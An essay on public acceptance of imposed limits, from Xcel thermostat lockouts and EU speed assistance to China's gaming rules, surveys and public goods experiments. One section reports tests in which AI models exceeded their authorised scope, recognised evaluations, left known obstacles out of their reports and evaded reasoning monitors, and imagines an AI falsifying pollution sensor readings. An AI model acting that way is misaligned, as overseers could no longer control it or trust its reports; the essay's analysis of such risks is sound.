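On 30 August 2022, about 22,000 households in Colorado couldn't lower their own thermostats. Their utility, Xcel Energy, had taken control of their air conditioning to reduce demand because the weather was hot and a power plant had unexpectedly gone offline. In Denver7's report *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, one customer said his thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) while it was 90°F (32°C) outside. Others said their homes had reached 88°F (31°C).

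The Xcel customers who lost control of their thermostats had all joined the programme voluntarily. KNSI's *22,000 Colorado Xcel Energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022) reports that about 45,600 customers had enrolled, for $100 at the start and $25 a year. Customers could usually override the utility's settings, but the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) explains that the terms let Xcel lock thermostats in an energy emergency. Xcel had never done so before in the programme's six years, according to Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022).

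For six years, Xcel had the power to intervene in these customers' homes, and many of them probably forgot about it or never knew. They had agreed to it, so the lockout wasn't an imposed limit in the sense used here. But some told KNSI that they felt dumb for signing up, which suggests that accepting the terms in a calm year had not meant much to them. Xcel replied that the programme is voluntary. That is a good answer to the complaint that Xcel had no right to lock the thermostat, but it doesn't help anyone who was ill in a house at 31 °C.

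Xcel's count of locked thermostats doesn't measure how much electricity it saved. But if each of the 22,000 lockouts reduced a home's demand by 1 kilowatt, together they reduced demand by 22 megawatts. Xcel would have had to black out more than 7,000 homes to get the same reduction, assuming each was using 3 kilowatts. Many people would prefer 22,000 hot homes to 7,000 without power, particularly if the people in the hot homes had volunteered and been paid.

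Letting customers override the lockout would have been kinder but less useful, because they would most want to do so on the hottest afternoons, when the grid is under the most strain. In randomised trials in Californian homes, the economist Alec Brandon and colleagues (2022) found that smart thermostats made no significant difference to energy use, largely because people overrode the efficient settings. The trials measured everyday savings rather than savings in emergencies, so they don't show that utility control fails. But engineers can greatly overestimate what a device will save if they assume that people will leave it alone.

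As a middle course between a free override and none, Xcel could have exempted people with medical conditions and charged everyone else a few dollars to override the lock. As with the farmer's water, the people who most needed cooling could then have had it, as long as they could afford the fee.

Utilities can also manage demand without remote control. Several in Colorado, including Xcel, charge more for electricity at peak times, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Demand Response*. Utilities can also ask customers to use less electricity, as Xcel did in an emergency alert in August 2025, when high temperatures again coincided with a plant outage. An appeal leaves customers in control of their thermostats, but it relies on people conserving electricity when their neighbours may not, which is the problem Hardin and Schelling described.

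### Cars that know the speed limit

About 23,000 people died on the EU's roads in 2019, according to the European Commission (2021), which calls excessive or inappropriate speed a major threat to road safety. The EU therefore requires intelligent speed assistance in new types of vehicle approved since July 2022 and in all new vehicles since July 2024. The car works out the speed limit from cameras and satellite positioning. The rule is much weaker than it sounds in some news reports, such as TimesLIVE's *Anti-speeding device now mandatory for new cars in the EU* (2022), which call this automatic speed-limiting technology.

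Fleetpoint lists four kinds of feedback that carmakers may choose from. A car can sound a warning, vibrate, push back through the accelerator pedal or reduce its own speed. The first two only warn the driver, and a driver can override the others by pressing the accelerator a little harder. The mandate therefore binds carmakers, who must install the system, far more than it binds drivers. The road-safety group ETSC noticed this gap and, in *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021), urged carmakers to go beyond the legal minimum.

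Most of the evidence on such systems comes from models and trials. The transport researchers Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate (2005) predicted that a compulsory speed limiter with no override would prevent about 37 per cent of fatal crashes in Britain, and that a system that only advised drivers would prevent about half that share. They based both figures on expected changes in driving speeds rather than on crash counts.

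An override matters more than the average figures suggest, because the drivers who use it may be the ones who most need to slow down. In British road trials of a speed limiter with an override, Lai and Carsten (2012) found that the limiter reduced speeding, but that drivers tended to override it where it was probably needed most. New York City had better results in 2022 with 50 of its own vehicles, whose drivers kept to the limit 99 per cent of the time. But they were city employees driving for work, and private motorists in a hurry may behave differently.

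It is too early to say how many lives the EU rule has saved. Most cars on European roads are older than the 2024 requirement. The same regulations also require new cars to have automatic emergency braking and several other safety devices, so if crashes fall, researchers will have to work out how much each device contributed.

Some American states are trying a stricter limiter on far fewer people. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 lets courts order one for certain drivers convicted of reckless driving. Washington state will require limiters from 2029 for some drivers who have lost their licences for speeding, and will let them override the device a few times a month. These drivers have less reason to feel insulted than everyone else would, because a court or licensing authority is responding to their own conduct rather than to how people in general behave. The limiter may also leave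 them freer than the usual penalty of losing their licence, which would bar them from driving even to work.

The father with the choking son could use one of Washington's overrides without first having to prove that he needed it, while a driver who wanted to speed every day would soon run out. Limiting the number of overrides is a simple way to avoid having a machine judge an emergency in a few seconds, which would be hard even for a very intelligent one.

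### Children's gaming in China

China has gone furthest in trying to remove an option. From November 2019, minors could play online games for an hour and a half on weekdays and three hours on holidays, and not at all between 10 pm and 8 am. TechSpot reports that in 2021 the government reduced this to one hour, from 8 to 9 pm, on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Minors can now play for three hours in an ordinary week. Games companies must check players' identities, and the largest, Tencent, also scans the faces of some adult account holders who play late at night.

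The best-known independent test of China's 2019 playtime rules found no sign that they worked. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared play before and after the rules took effect, using records from games built with Unity, a popular software package. According to PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working*, the study counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on at least six days a week. Under the rules, an account was 1.14 times more likely to show heavy play in any given week. The researchers had decided in advance to ignore any effect smaller than a factor of two, so they treated this as no meaningful change.

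The sample covered 7.04 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion profiles, but The Star's *Researchers question the effectiveness of China’s game time restrictions for minors* (2023) notes that the records did not include players' ages. If one heavy player in five was a minor, and the rules had stopped all of these minors from playing heavily while adults carried on as before, heavy play would have fallen by only a fifth. The policy would have fully succeeded, but the fall would have been well below the researchers' threshold. A fall of that size should still have been visible in such a large sample. Heavy play rose slightly instead, but a change in adults' habits could have hidden a fall among minors.

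The other problem is that the study measured play per profile, and many players must have had several profiles, because there were more profiles than China's roughly 1.4 billion people. Each profile averaged only about three hours of play over the whole study. A boy who plays three games for two hours each in one evening might appear in the data as three moderate players.

Zendle and colleagues also checked the stricter 2021 rules and reached the same conclusion. Tencent, by contrast, said that minors accounted for 0.7 per cent of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4 per cent a year earlier. Tencent had a reason to publish good news, because it wanted to satisfy the government, but both results could be accurate. If a girl plays on her grandmother's account, Tencent doesn't count her as a minor, but Unity's records still include her play.

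Account borrowing is common enough that people make money from it. In 2021 Tencent took action against more than 20 online platforms that rented or sold accounts. Stricter identity checks would catch more children, but they would also make more adults scan their faces at home to prove they aren't children. A few hours of weekend gaming does most teenagers little damage, so preventing it does not obviously justify the extra scans.

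China's rules restrict choice far more severely than London's charge does, yet the evidence that they work is weaker. One likely reason is that a child can easily play on a borrowed account, while a London driver who wants to escape the charge has to hide a number plate and risk prosecution. Another is that London drivers could comply without giving up much, by replacing a van they would have had to replace eventually, while a teenager who wants to play on a Tuesday has no approved alternative that he likes nearly as much.

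### Limits that grew

Three of the four systems became wider or stricter within a few years. London's zone grew from the centre to the whole city, and China cut permitted play from an hour and a half on weekdays to none from Monday to Thursday. In 2023 China's internet regulator also proposed daily limits on children's smartphone use, from 40 minutes for those under eight to two hours for 16- and 17-year-olds. The EU's rule expanded from new types of vehicle to all new vehicles, although legislators had announced the dates for both stages from the start.

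Expanding a limit is not necessarily an abuse, because if a charge works in the centre of a city, people in the suburbs may reasonably want cleaner air too. Khan held a public consultation before he extended the zone, opponents challenged him in court, and voters could have removed him. Chinese families had no comparable way to stop the government from reducing their children's playing time.

Extending a system to a new purpose is harder to defend than extending it to a larger area, because people who accepted it for one purpose may never have accepted the other. London, for example, first installed its number-plate cameras in 2003 to collect a congestion charge. In 2007 the Home Office gave counter-terrorism police access to the data in real time, and in 2015 Boris Johnson, then Mayor, approved wider access for investigating ordinary crime. A driver who pays to reduce congestion has not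 agreed to let the police follow her movements, and paying the charge doesn't exempt her, though many Londoners may be glad that the police can trace a murderer's car.

Cost helps explain why this happens. A government that wanted to track every car in a city would have to persuade people to pay for thousands of cameras. Once cameras are installed for another reason, tracking cars costs little more than access to a database. A general-purpose AI would make extensions cheaper still, since its operator could simply ask the same system that reads number plates to estimate who drives to political meetings.

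Limits can also be dropped when they are no longer needed. The Greater London Authority says officials in Leeds concluded in 2020 that a planned clean air zone was no longer necessary because it had already achieved its aims. Drivers and companies had changed their vehicles in advance, as many did in London. An AI's power to impose limits could similarly be designed to lapse once pollution had stayed below an agreed level for several years, unless elected politicians voted to renew it.

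Four well-known systems are not enough to show how often limits spread, partly because people hear more about the ones that do. They do show that the danger comes from easy reuse and weak opposition as well as bad intentions. A surveillance state can develop without anyone planning it if people keep approving useful exceptions.

### Would a more capable system keep to its mandate?

People chose every extension described so far. A camera that reads number plates can't decide to ration petrol to improve the air, but recent tests show that an AI that plans and acts for itself could go beyond its instructions.

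In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and that it had resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access.

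The risk that a model will exceed its permissions does not seem to grow steadily with capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will do so when its task is difficult or impossible. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But the next version had enough trouble staying within scope that OpenAI withheld it. A good result for one model is therefore not much of a guarantee about its replacement, and a government that used an AI to enforce limits would have to repeat its tests after every update.

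Even a model that stays within its mandate in all of 100 independent trials could have a true failure rate as high as about 3 per cent. That might be acceptable for software that drafts letters, but at that rate an AI that set a million quotas a year could exceed its authority 30,000 times.

Tests are even less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects one, as drivers do when they brake for a visible speed camera. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI also found that the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. On most other measures of whether it behaves as intended, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

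These findings come mainly from software tasks, and none of the models was governing people. Leaving a test environment to finish a programming task is very different from taking over a city's transport policy, but the pressure to overstep could be similar. Suppose a city tells an AI to keep nitrogen dioxide below a legal limit and lets it adjust only the daily charge. In a still, cold week, no charge may be high enough to meet the limit. An AI focused on the target might try to close roads it had no authority over, or alter the readings from a sensor beside a bus depot.

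The city could train the AI to resist such shortcuts, but it would be safer if the AI also couldn't take them. It could be allowed to read the sensors but not change their records, and to propose a higher charge but not impose one above the council's ceiling. It would not need access to traffic lights, police databases or home thermostats. London's cameras have stayed within their technical limits because they lack the means to exceed them, and OpenAI took a similar precaution when it cut its models off from the internet.

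Such restrictions are much easier to place on an AI that enforces rules than on one that makes them. An AI that issues charges needs only a list of number plates and a way to send bills, while one that had to protect the whole climate would need far more connections, each giving it another way to exceed its mandate.

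## What people say they would accept

Elections seldom show whether people accept a particular limit, because voters have to choose between whole programmes. Some of the Londoners who re-elected their mayor may have disliked the charge on older vehicles but liked his housing policy. In a survey, researchers can ask people directly whether they would accept a limit, and separately whether they would accept an AI setting it. One person might give up flying if parliament required it but not if an AI did, while another might trust an AI more than parliament and still not want to give up flying.

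### Environmental limits in Britain

Just before COP26, the United Nations climate conference of 2021, pollsters found that 79 per cent of UK respondents "would accept stricter rules and environmental regulations". But 44 per cent said they didn't really need to change their habits. The two figures add up to 123 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 23 per cent of respondents held both views.

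An article in The Conversation gives two possible explanations. Few people may be willing to change how they live, or people may realise that one household can achieve little in a country where 87 per cent of home heating systems use gas and flights are much cheaper than trains. In the second case, they resemble Schelling's hockey player, who would happily wear a helmet if the league made everyone wear one. The poll can't show which is right, because respondents had to imagine the rules. Someone who pictured a charge for plastic bags could give the same answer as someone who pictured a ban on holiday flights.

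The researcher who wrote the article, from the British energy demand research centre CREDS, asked people about more specific limits. The research included interviews with people from 30 households that used a lot of energy, some of whom took up to 60 flights a year. In four workshops, people with different levels of energy use also compared four kinds of policy.

| Policy | What the government would do | What the workshops made of it |
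|---|---|---|
| Structural change | Provide low-carbon options and remove high-carbon ones | The overall preference, though without a clear consensus |
| Economic measures | Change the prices of goods and services | Useful as a support |
| Rationing | Set strict allowances for energy, miles or trips | A last resort |
| Information and advice | Encourage people to change voluntarily | Likely to work only after the available options had changed |

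Participants worried that taxes would stop only the poor. One said that any restriction has to apply across the board and that "everyone has to be cut off at the same point". Rationing does this more strictly than any other policy, yet participants ranked it last. Structural change may have appealed to them because it can stop everyone at the same point without an official refusing anybody. For example, if no shop sells inefficient freezers, nobody has an allowance to use up. Participants also wanted the government to provide alternatives first, such as better public transport before new charges on driving.

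Participants thought it was fair to limit luxuries such as frequent holiday flights. Most people don't fly often, so this limit would be easy for them to support. But some of the heavy energy users also wanted higher taxes on their own flights and expensive cars. With only thirty households, the study can't show how common such people are.

The think tank Demos reported much higher support when it asked people to prioritise policies that would help the UK meet its climate commitments. Between 84 and 96 per cent supported measures that included flight levies, carbon taxes and restrictions on cars in cities. But choosing among ways to reach a target is different from deciding whether to accept any limit. Someone who hates flight levies may still choose them if they think the alternative is a tax on their heating.

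### Rights during the pandemic

For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues surveyed people living under COVID-19 restrictions, collecting about 550,000 responses in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. They asked how willing people were to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms, in a crisis like the current one, for the health and well-being of the whole society. They counted anyone who answered 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10 as willing.

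At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77 per cent of people were willing to sacrifice their rights, ranging from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China, with the United States at about 61 per cent. People were less willing when the question named a particular right. In a more detailed survey of seven countries, about 72 per cent would sacrifice their rights in general, but 58 per cent would relax privacy protections and let the government access their personal data. Only 45 per cent would suspend democratic procedures, a question the researchers did not ask in China. So a figure like 79 per cent for unspecified "stricter rules" probably overstates how many people would accept any particular rule.

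The researchers also asked people how many lives a policy would have to save, out of every 100 the virus would otherwise take, for them to support it. The average answer was 43 for a recommendation to stay at home and 52 for arresting people who went out without permission. These answers are hard to take literally, because a recommendation forces nobody to do anything, and one might expect most people to support it if it saved even two or three lives in 100. Many respondents may have chosen a number near the middle of the scale.

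People who worried more about their health were more willing to give up rights, and an experiment suggests that the worry was a cause. Alsan and colleagues showed a random half of the participants outside China how quickly the virus could spread and overwhelm hospitals. They estimate that an increase in worry of one standard deviation, a large change, raises the share willing to sacrifice their own rights by 16 percentage points. The material increased worry by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, which implies that it raised the share by about two points.

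Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023), in *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic*, also tried the opposite approach with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Participants became less willing to sacrifice rights after being told how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. What people say they would accept therefore depends partly on which danger they have just heard about, so a government that controlled the news could raise its own approval by talking about floods and not about wrongful arrests.

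Willingness also fell between March and mid-June 2020, as cases dropped and people worried less. Climate change will remain a threat for decades, but support that depends on alarm may fade much sooner. People in the poorest quarter were also 14 points less willing to sacrifice their rights than those in the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. The researchers suggest that people with little money or influence have few ways to protect themselves other than their rights. Support among those with most to fear from a limit can therefore be much lower than the average of 77 per cent.

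### Letting an AI decide

None of these questions mentions an AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asks about AI in its Global Dialogues, online surveys in which participants also vote on each other's answers. Round 9, in 2026, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

| Subject of the question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The best way to handle community decisions | An AI helps people understand the issues, and they decide | 49.7% |
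| | A human decides on their behalf | 8.4% |
| | An AI decides on their behalf | 3.7% |
| What an AI should do, supposing it decides more accurately than humans | It should never set a criminal sentence | 70.6% |
| | It should never decide the rules everyone lives under | 65.8% |
| A quick answer from an AI that applies existing rules, or a longer meeting in person | Prefer the AI | 33.0% |
| Whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | Agree | 36.6% |

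Only 3.7 per cent of participants wanted an AI to decide for them, and only 8.4 per cent wanted a human to. They mainly objected to anyone deciding on their behalf. Participants could also choose to decide for themselves, which is realistic for a village playground but not for a national petrol ration. If the only choice had been between an AI and a parliament, more than 3.7 per cent might have chosen the AI.

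The 65.8 per cent who chose "never" are better evidence against an AI rule-maker, because the question was about an AI that would be more accurate. Also, people who would let an AI make rules in a dire emergency had no reason to choose "never". About a third of participants didn't rule the idea out, though this doesn't mean they wanted it.

Many participants agreed with the explanation that humans should decide because humans are affected and the AI is not. An AI that rationed heating, for example, would not get cold. People usually want a judge to have no personal stake in a case, but a judge, unlike the AI, still has to live under the same laws as everyone else.

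Estlund's distinction between knowing best and having the right to rule seems to match how many people think. While 36.6 per cent said that an AI could make better decisions than their representatives, only 3.7 per cent wanted one to make community decisions for them. Even if everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one, about nine in ten of those who thought an AI could decide better did not choose to let it. The comparison is rough because one question was about representatives and the other about community decisions, but the gap is large.

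### Why 58 per cent became 37

A year earlier, participants in the Global Dialogues had seemed much keener on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that 58 per cent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than "local elected representatives". The 2026 figure of 36.6 per cent refers to "elected representatives", without the word "local".

Chance is a poor explanation for the 21-point drop. If both figures came from random samples of about a thousand people, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. The drop also doesn't continue an earlier trend, since agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*.

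The wording may explain part of the gap. A question about "local" representatives may remind people of a councillor who disappointed them, while "elected representatives" may remind them of a national parliament. The setting also changed. Round 9 was about AI and democracy, so participants may have been thinking harder about what representatives are for. People may also have become less impressed with AI, or a different mix of people may have taken part. The wording and the round changed together, so the two percentages can't show how much each mattered. Researchers could find out by giving each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

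Until someone does that, quoting either figure as the share of humanity that prefers AI to politicians would be a mistake. Even then, the answers wouldn't show who people think should make decisions, because both questions are only about who could make better ones.

In 2025, 28 per cent of participants also agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. That share is surprisingly large, because these participants appear to endorse the behaviour that made OpenAI withhold a model. But the statement is vague. One participant may have imagined an AI that lets an ambulance through a red light, and another an AI that ignores a referendum. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, and this one is easier to agree with because it doesn't specify who the outcome would be better for.

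### An AI that speaks for nature

The closest question to a green Leviathan in the published Global Dialogues findings comes from a round on animal communication, with 1,057 participants in 67 countries. They read about a future society "governed by AI systems" that combine data from people, environmental sensors and wildlife to guide decisions on matters such as urban planning and conservation zones. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How does the world feel about the possibility of understanding other species?* reports that 59.2 per cent found this vision somewhat appealing and 20.0 per cent found it very appealing.

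This result doesn't show that four-fifths of people would let an AI restrict them to protect nature. The AI in the question *guides* community decisions, so it could be only an adviser, despite the word "governed". A conservation zone might well stop people from building or fishing, but the question includes nobody who loses a house or a job. It also describes the society as "ecocentric" and "integrated", and participants had already spent the survey thinking about what animals might say. A question about an AI that closes a fishery against the wishes of the local crews would test this much better.

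### Enforcing rules and writing them

Americans seem to distinguish between AI uses roughly as one would expect from the domination objection. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 US adults to rate a range of uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

| Use of AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Determining criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 |
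| Drafting new political policies | 2.62 |
| Monitoring violations of social norms in public spaces | 3.42 |
| Deciding who is eligible for government benefits | 3.59 |
| Issuing traffic tickets and minor penalties automatically | 3.70 |
| Predicting and preventing crimes | 4.00 |
| Monitoring public spaces for possible crimes | 4.35 |

A rating of 4 is neutral, so on average people mildly disapproved even of automatic traffic tickets, though they found them much more acceptable than an AI that drafts policies. People could also tick any of five descriptions that they thought applied to each use. For drafting policies, 65 per cent ticked that it reduces accountability and only 29 per cent that it benefits someone. For traffic tickets, 52 per cent ticked reduced accountability and 56 per cent ticked a benefit.

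The low rating for drafting is somewhat odd, because a legislature can reject a draft. That makes an AI that only writes drafts an adviser, the role that half the participants in Round 9 liked best. But the description leaves out who would approve the policies, and some people may have assumed that nobody would. Voter influence could also help explain the rating, since an AI that writes proposals for politicians may not give voters more influence the way one that explains proposals to them does.

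Small differences in the table mean little. Each participant rated only 12 of the 50 uses, so about 70 people rated each one. The gap of 0.3 between traffic tickets and preventing crimes could easily be chance. If it is real, it may be because most people can imagine getting a speeding ticket, but few expect an AI to identify them as a future criminal.

People with more experience of AI generally found its uses more acceptable. Familiarity may make people more comfortable with AI, or people who like AI may use it more. The study doesn't show which, so it isn't a good reason to predict that opposition to an AI rule-maker will fade as people get used to chatbots.

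### Tegmark's benevolent dictator

The physicist Max Tegmark has asked about AI rule much more directly. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes 12 possible futures, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises. In several of them, someone limits what people can do.

| Scenario | Who is in control | How people experience it |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society and enforces strict rules | Everybody knows, and most people think it is a good thing |
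| Protector god | An AI intervenes in ways that preserve people's feeling of control | Many people doubt that the AI exists |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes as little as it can while preventing another superintelligence | Technological progress stops for good |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans around | People feel like zoo animals and lament their fate |
| 1984 | Humans run a surveillance state that bans some AI research | People live under constant watch |

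In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked people which future they preferred and who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. He ran the survey for the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced technology, and published the first 14,866 people's answers. Anyone could take part, so the results describe people interested enough in superintelligence to fill in a questionnaire about it, and the large number of responses doesn't make the sample representative.

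Another problem with using the benevolent dictator scenario to test acceptance is that its description already says most people approve. Someone who chooses it is choosing a dictatorship whose subjects are content, much as the Grand Inquisitor promised, so the choice doesn't show whether people would actually be content. The protector god scenario also leaves acceptance untested, because people can't accept or reject a ruler they don't know about. On Pettit's view, that ruler would still dominate them.

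### Who answers, and what it costs them

Most of these researchers recruited people online, often from panels whose members take surveys for small rewards. The Collective Intelligence Project says Round 9 is not a representative poll. Its participants were mostly urban and comfortable with technology, and 67 per cent were under 35. If 45 per cent of the younger participants and 20 per cent of the older ones thought an AI could decide better than representatives, the overall figure would be about 37 per cent, close to the real one. If opinions within each age group were the same in a country where only a third of adults were under 35, the figure would be about 28 per cent.

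Alsan and colleagues used much larger samples that matched each country's population by age, sex and region, and reweighting the answers changed their results little. But their surveys still included too few very poor people, who might suffer most under a ration or a price.

Saying yes in a survey also commits people to nothing. In the seven-country survey during the pandemic, about 58 per cent of people said they would relax privacy protections, but only about 48 per cent wanted a link to a contact-tracing app. Some may have distrusted that particular app, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone was insincere. Alsan and colleagues also tested their questions on a separate group, who could ask the researchers to donate $1,000 to organisations that defend civil liberties or to promote petitions against lockdowns. People's choices matched their survey answers fairly well. This is some evidence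 that the answers reflect people's real views, but the researchers supplied the money, and nobody had to stay at home as a result of saying yes.

People may also assume that a limit will mainly affect others. In the round on animal communication, 84.9 per cent wanted strict rules on how companies that profit from animals use AI to understand them, and very few participants can have owned such a company. In the pandemic surveys, however, about 72 per cent were willing to sacrifice their own rights and about 71 per cent to impose strict limits on other people's, which is some evidence against this explanation. But lockdowns applied to nearly everyone, so respondents had little reason to expect that only others would be restricted, whereas the burden of a limit on flights or beef depends on how much a person flies or how much beef they eat.

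### A question that would settle more

A better survey would describe one specific limit, say what the respondent would have to give up, and change only who sets it. For example, researchers could tell people that they may take one return flight every two years and that this will keep the country within its carbon budget. One group would read that parliament set the limit, a second that an AI set it but parliament can overrule the AI, and a third that an AI set it and nobody can overrule the AI. Three more groups would read the same three versions, but with a limit that affects only private jets.

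The percentages below are invented, to show how such a survey could separate the reasons for refusing.

| Share who would accept the limit | Set by parliament | Set by an AI that parliament can overrule | Set by an AI that nobody can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only private jets | 85% | 80% | 55% |
| The respondent's own flights | 50% | 45% | 20% |

In this example, making the limit personal lowers acceptance by 35 points. Giving the decision to an AI lowers it by only 5 points if parliament stays in charge, but by 30 if it doesn't. People would mostly be objecting to a ruler they couldn't remove. If acceptance had instead fallen to 20 per cent as soon as an AI was involved, they would be objecting to the AI itself, and letting parliament overrule it would not reassure them.

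Each person should see only one version, since people who see several may adjust their answers to look consistent. About 400 people per version, or 2,400 altogether, would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference between two versions. The researchers should choose participants at random from the whole population instead of relying on volunteers.

Surveys should also replace the word "accept" with a list of things people might do, such as obeying the limit willingly, obeying it while voting to repeal it, protesting or looking for a way round it. A driver who pays London's driving charge and one who saws down a camera might both say they don't accept the charge, but only the second makes it harder to enforce.

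Even this survey would measure only what people predict about themselves. Respondents wouldn't have to give up a flight because of their answers, so it would help to compare those answers with experiments in which participants can lose real money.

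## What people choose when the limits are real

Many economic experiments on limits use a public goods game, played for real money. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and shares it equally among all players. Players face the same temptation as Schelling's whalers, and contributions usually shrink from round to round without further rules.

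### Moving to the group that punishes

The economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would choose to live under penalties. They put 84 people into seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of every round, each player joined one of two communities. Both played the same game, with 20 tokens per player and a fund that grew by 60 per cent, but in one community players could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

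If all 12 players were in the same community, one who contributed nothing would end up 17.3 tokens better off than if he had contributed all 20. If the others spent six tokens to punish him, he would lose 18, more than he had gained.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Players who chose the community with punishment | 37% | 93% |
| Average contribution there | 13.0 | 19.3 |
| Average contribution in the other community | 7.2 | 3.2 |
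| Average earnings with punishment | 39.2 | 51.4 |
| Average earnings without it | 44.3 | 41.9 |

At first the punishing community was poorer than the other, because its members spent tokens to punish others and lost tokens when they were punished. It pulled ahead only after about five rounds. A vote in the third round might therefore have abolished an arrangement that nearly everyone later chose, which is a reason not to review a new limit too soon.

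Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The main results held fully in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford only 64 per cent of players ended up in the community with punishment, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn reliably more in the last round. In every laboratory, more than half of the players chose that community from the start, so the initial reluctance did not reappear.

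These players were much more like the fishers of Alanya than the subjects of a green Leviathan, because they did the punishing themselves and anyone who disliked it could leave before the next round. Nobody can leave the atmosphere, so a climate limit also has to work on people who would leave if they could.

Punishment doesn't always make a group richer, either. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) describes 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on the group's welfare ranged from a 43 per cent improvement to a 44 per cent reduction. This effect depended most on whether players could talk to each other. An AI that judged a limit only by how many people complied could therefore miss that the limit was making them worse off.

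Gentler methods can lose their effect over time. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, had people draw from a shared resource with a default amount already filled in. A low default reduced how much people took at first, but they later took as much as people who had seen no default.

### The same fine, voted for or imposed

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether a rule works better when the people under it have voted for it. They put 276 Brown University students in groups of four. In each round, two members of a group played a prisoner's dilemma for points, with 50 points worth a dollar. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected while their partner cooperated. The instructions showed the new payoffs without using the word "fine".

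| What the two players do | Points without the fine | Points with the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 50 each | 50 each |
| One defects and the other cooperates | 60 for the defector, 10 for the cooperator | 48 for the defector, 10 for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 40 each | 40 each |

Without the fine, a player always earns more by defecting. With it, she earns more by cooperating only if her partner is at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate. The fine therefore makes cooperation possible but still risky, and whether players cooperate depends a great deal on what they expect of each other.

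A group that votes for a fine probably contains more people who like to cooperate, so comparing it with a group that had the fine imposed on it would be misleading. After each vote, a computer therefore decided at random whether to count it. If the vote didn't count, the computer also decided at random whether to apply the fine. Players learned whether the fine applied and whether their vote or the computer had decided this. The researchers could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine.

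| Share who cooperated in the first round under the fine | The group's vote imposed it | The computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| People who had voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| People who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| Everyone | 72% | 50% |

After adjusting for how people voted, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group had chosen it, and by 36 when the computer had. A vote might work just by showing people that others in their group favour cooperation. To test this, the researchers ran further sessions with 148 students and told them whether at least two members of their group had voted for the fine. Among supporters who knew that at least two had, but whose fine was imposed by the computer, 62.5 per cent cooperated, well short of 82. The information could explain only about a fifth of the difference.

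At first, people who lost the vote cooperated no more under a fine their group had chosen than under one chosen by the computer. They cooperated more for a few rounds later on, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners. So a vote may strengthen a limit mainly by motivating the people who wanted it, and some of the losers may cooperate only after the winners do.

*The Democracy Effect* confirms the effect in the 2010 data with a different statistical method, but finds none in an experiment where people did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. This may be because voting helps when people need confidence that others will comply. If so, a vote would matter more for a petrol ration than for a limit on how much salt each person eats. It would also matter little for a car that physically cannot exceed the speed limit, because the driver cannot choose whether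 to comply.

### What control costs

A limit can also make people less generous. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one player 120 points and let him transfer as many as he liked to a second player, who received two points for each one sent. The second player could trust him or require a small minimum transfer.

In the version with a minimum of 10 points, which 72 pairs of students played, people transferred about 23 points on average when the other player trusted them and set no minimum, and 17.5 when she imposed it. She received two points for each point transferred, so imposing the minimum reduced her income by about 11 points on average. The minimum did stop the most selfish people from giving nothing, but many who would have given much more cut their transfer, apparently because they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

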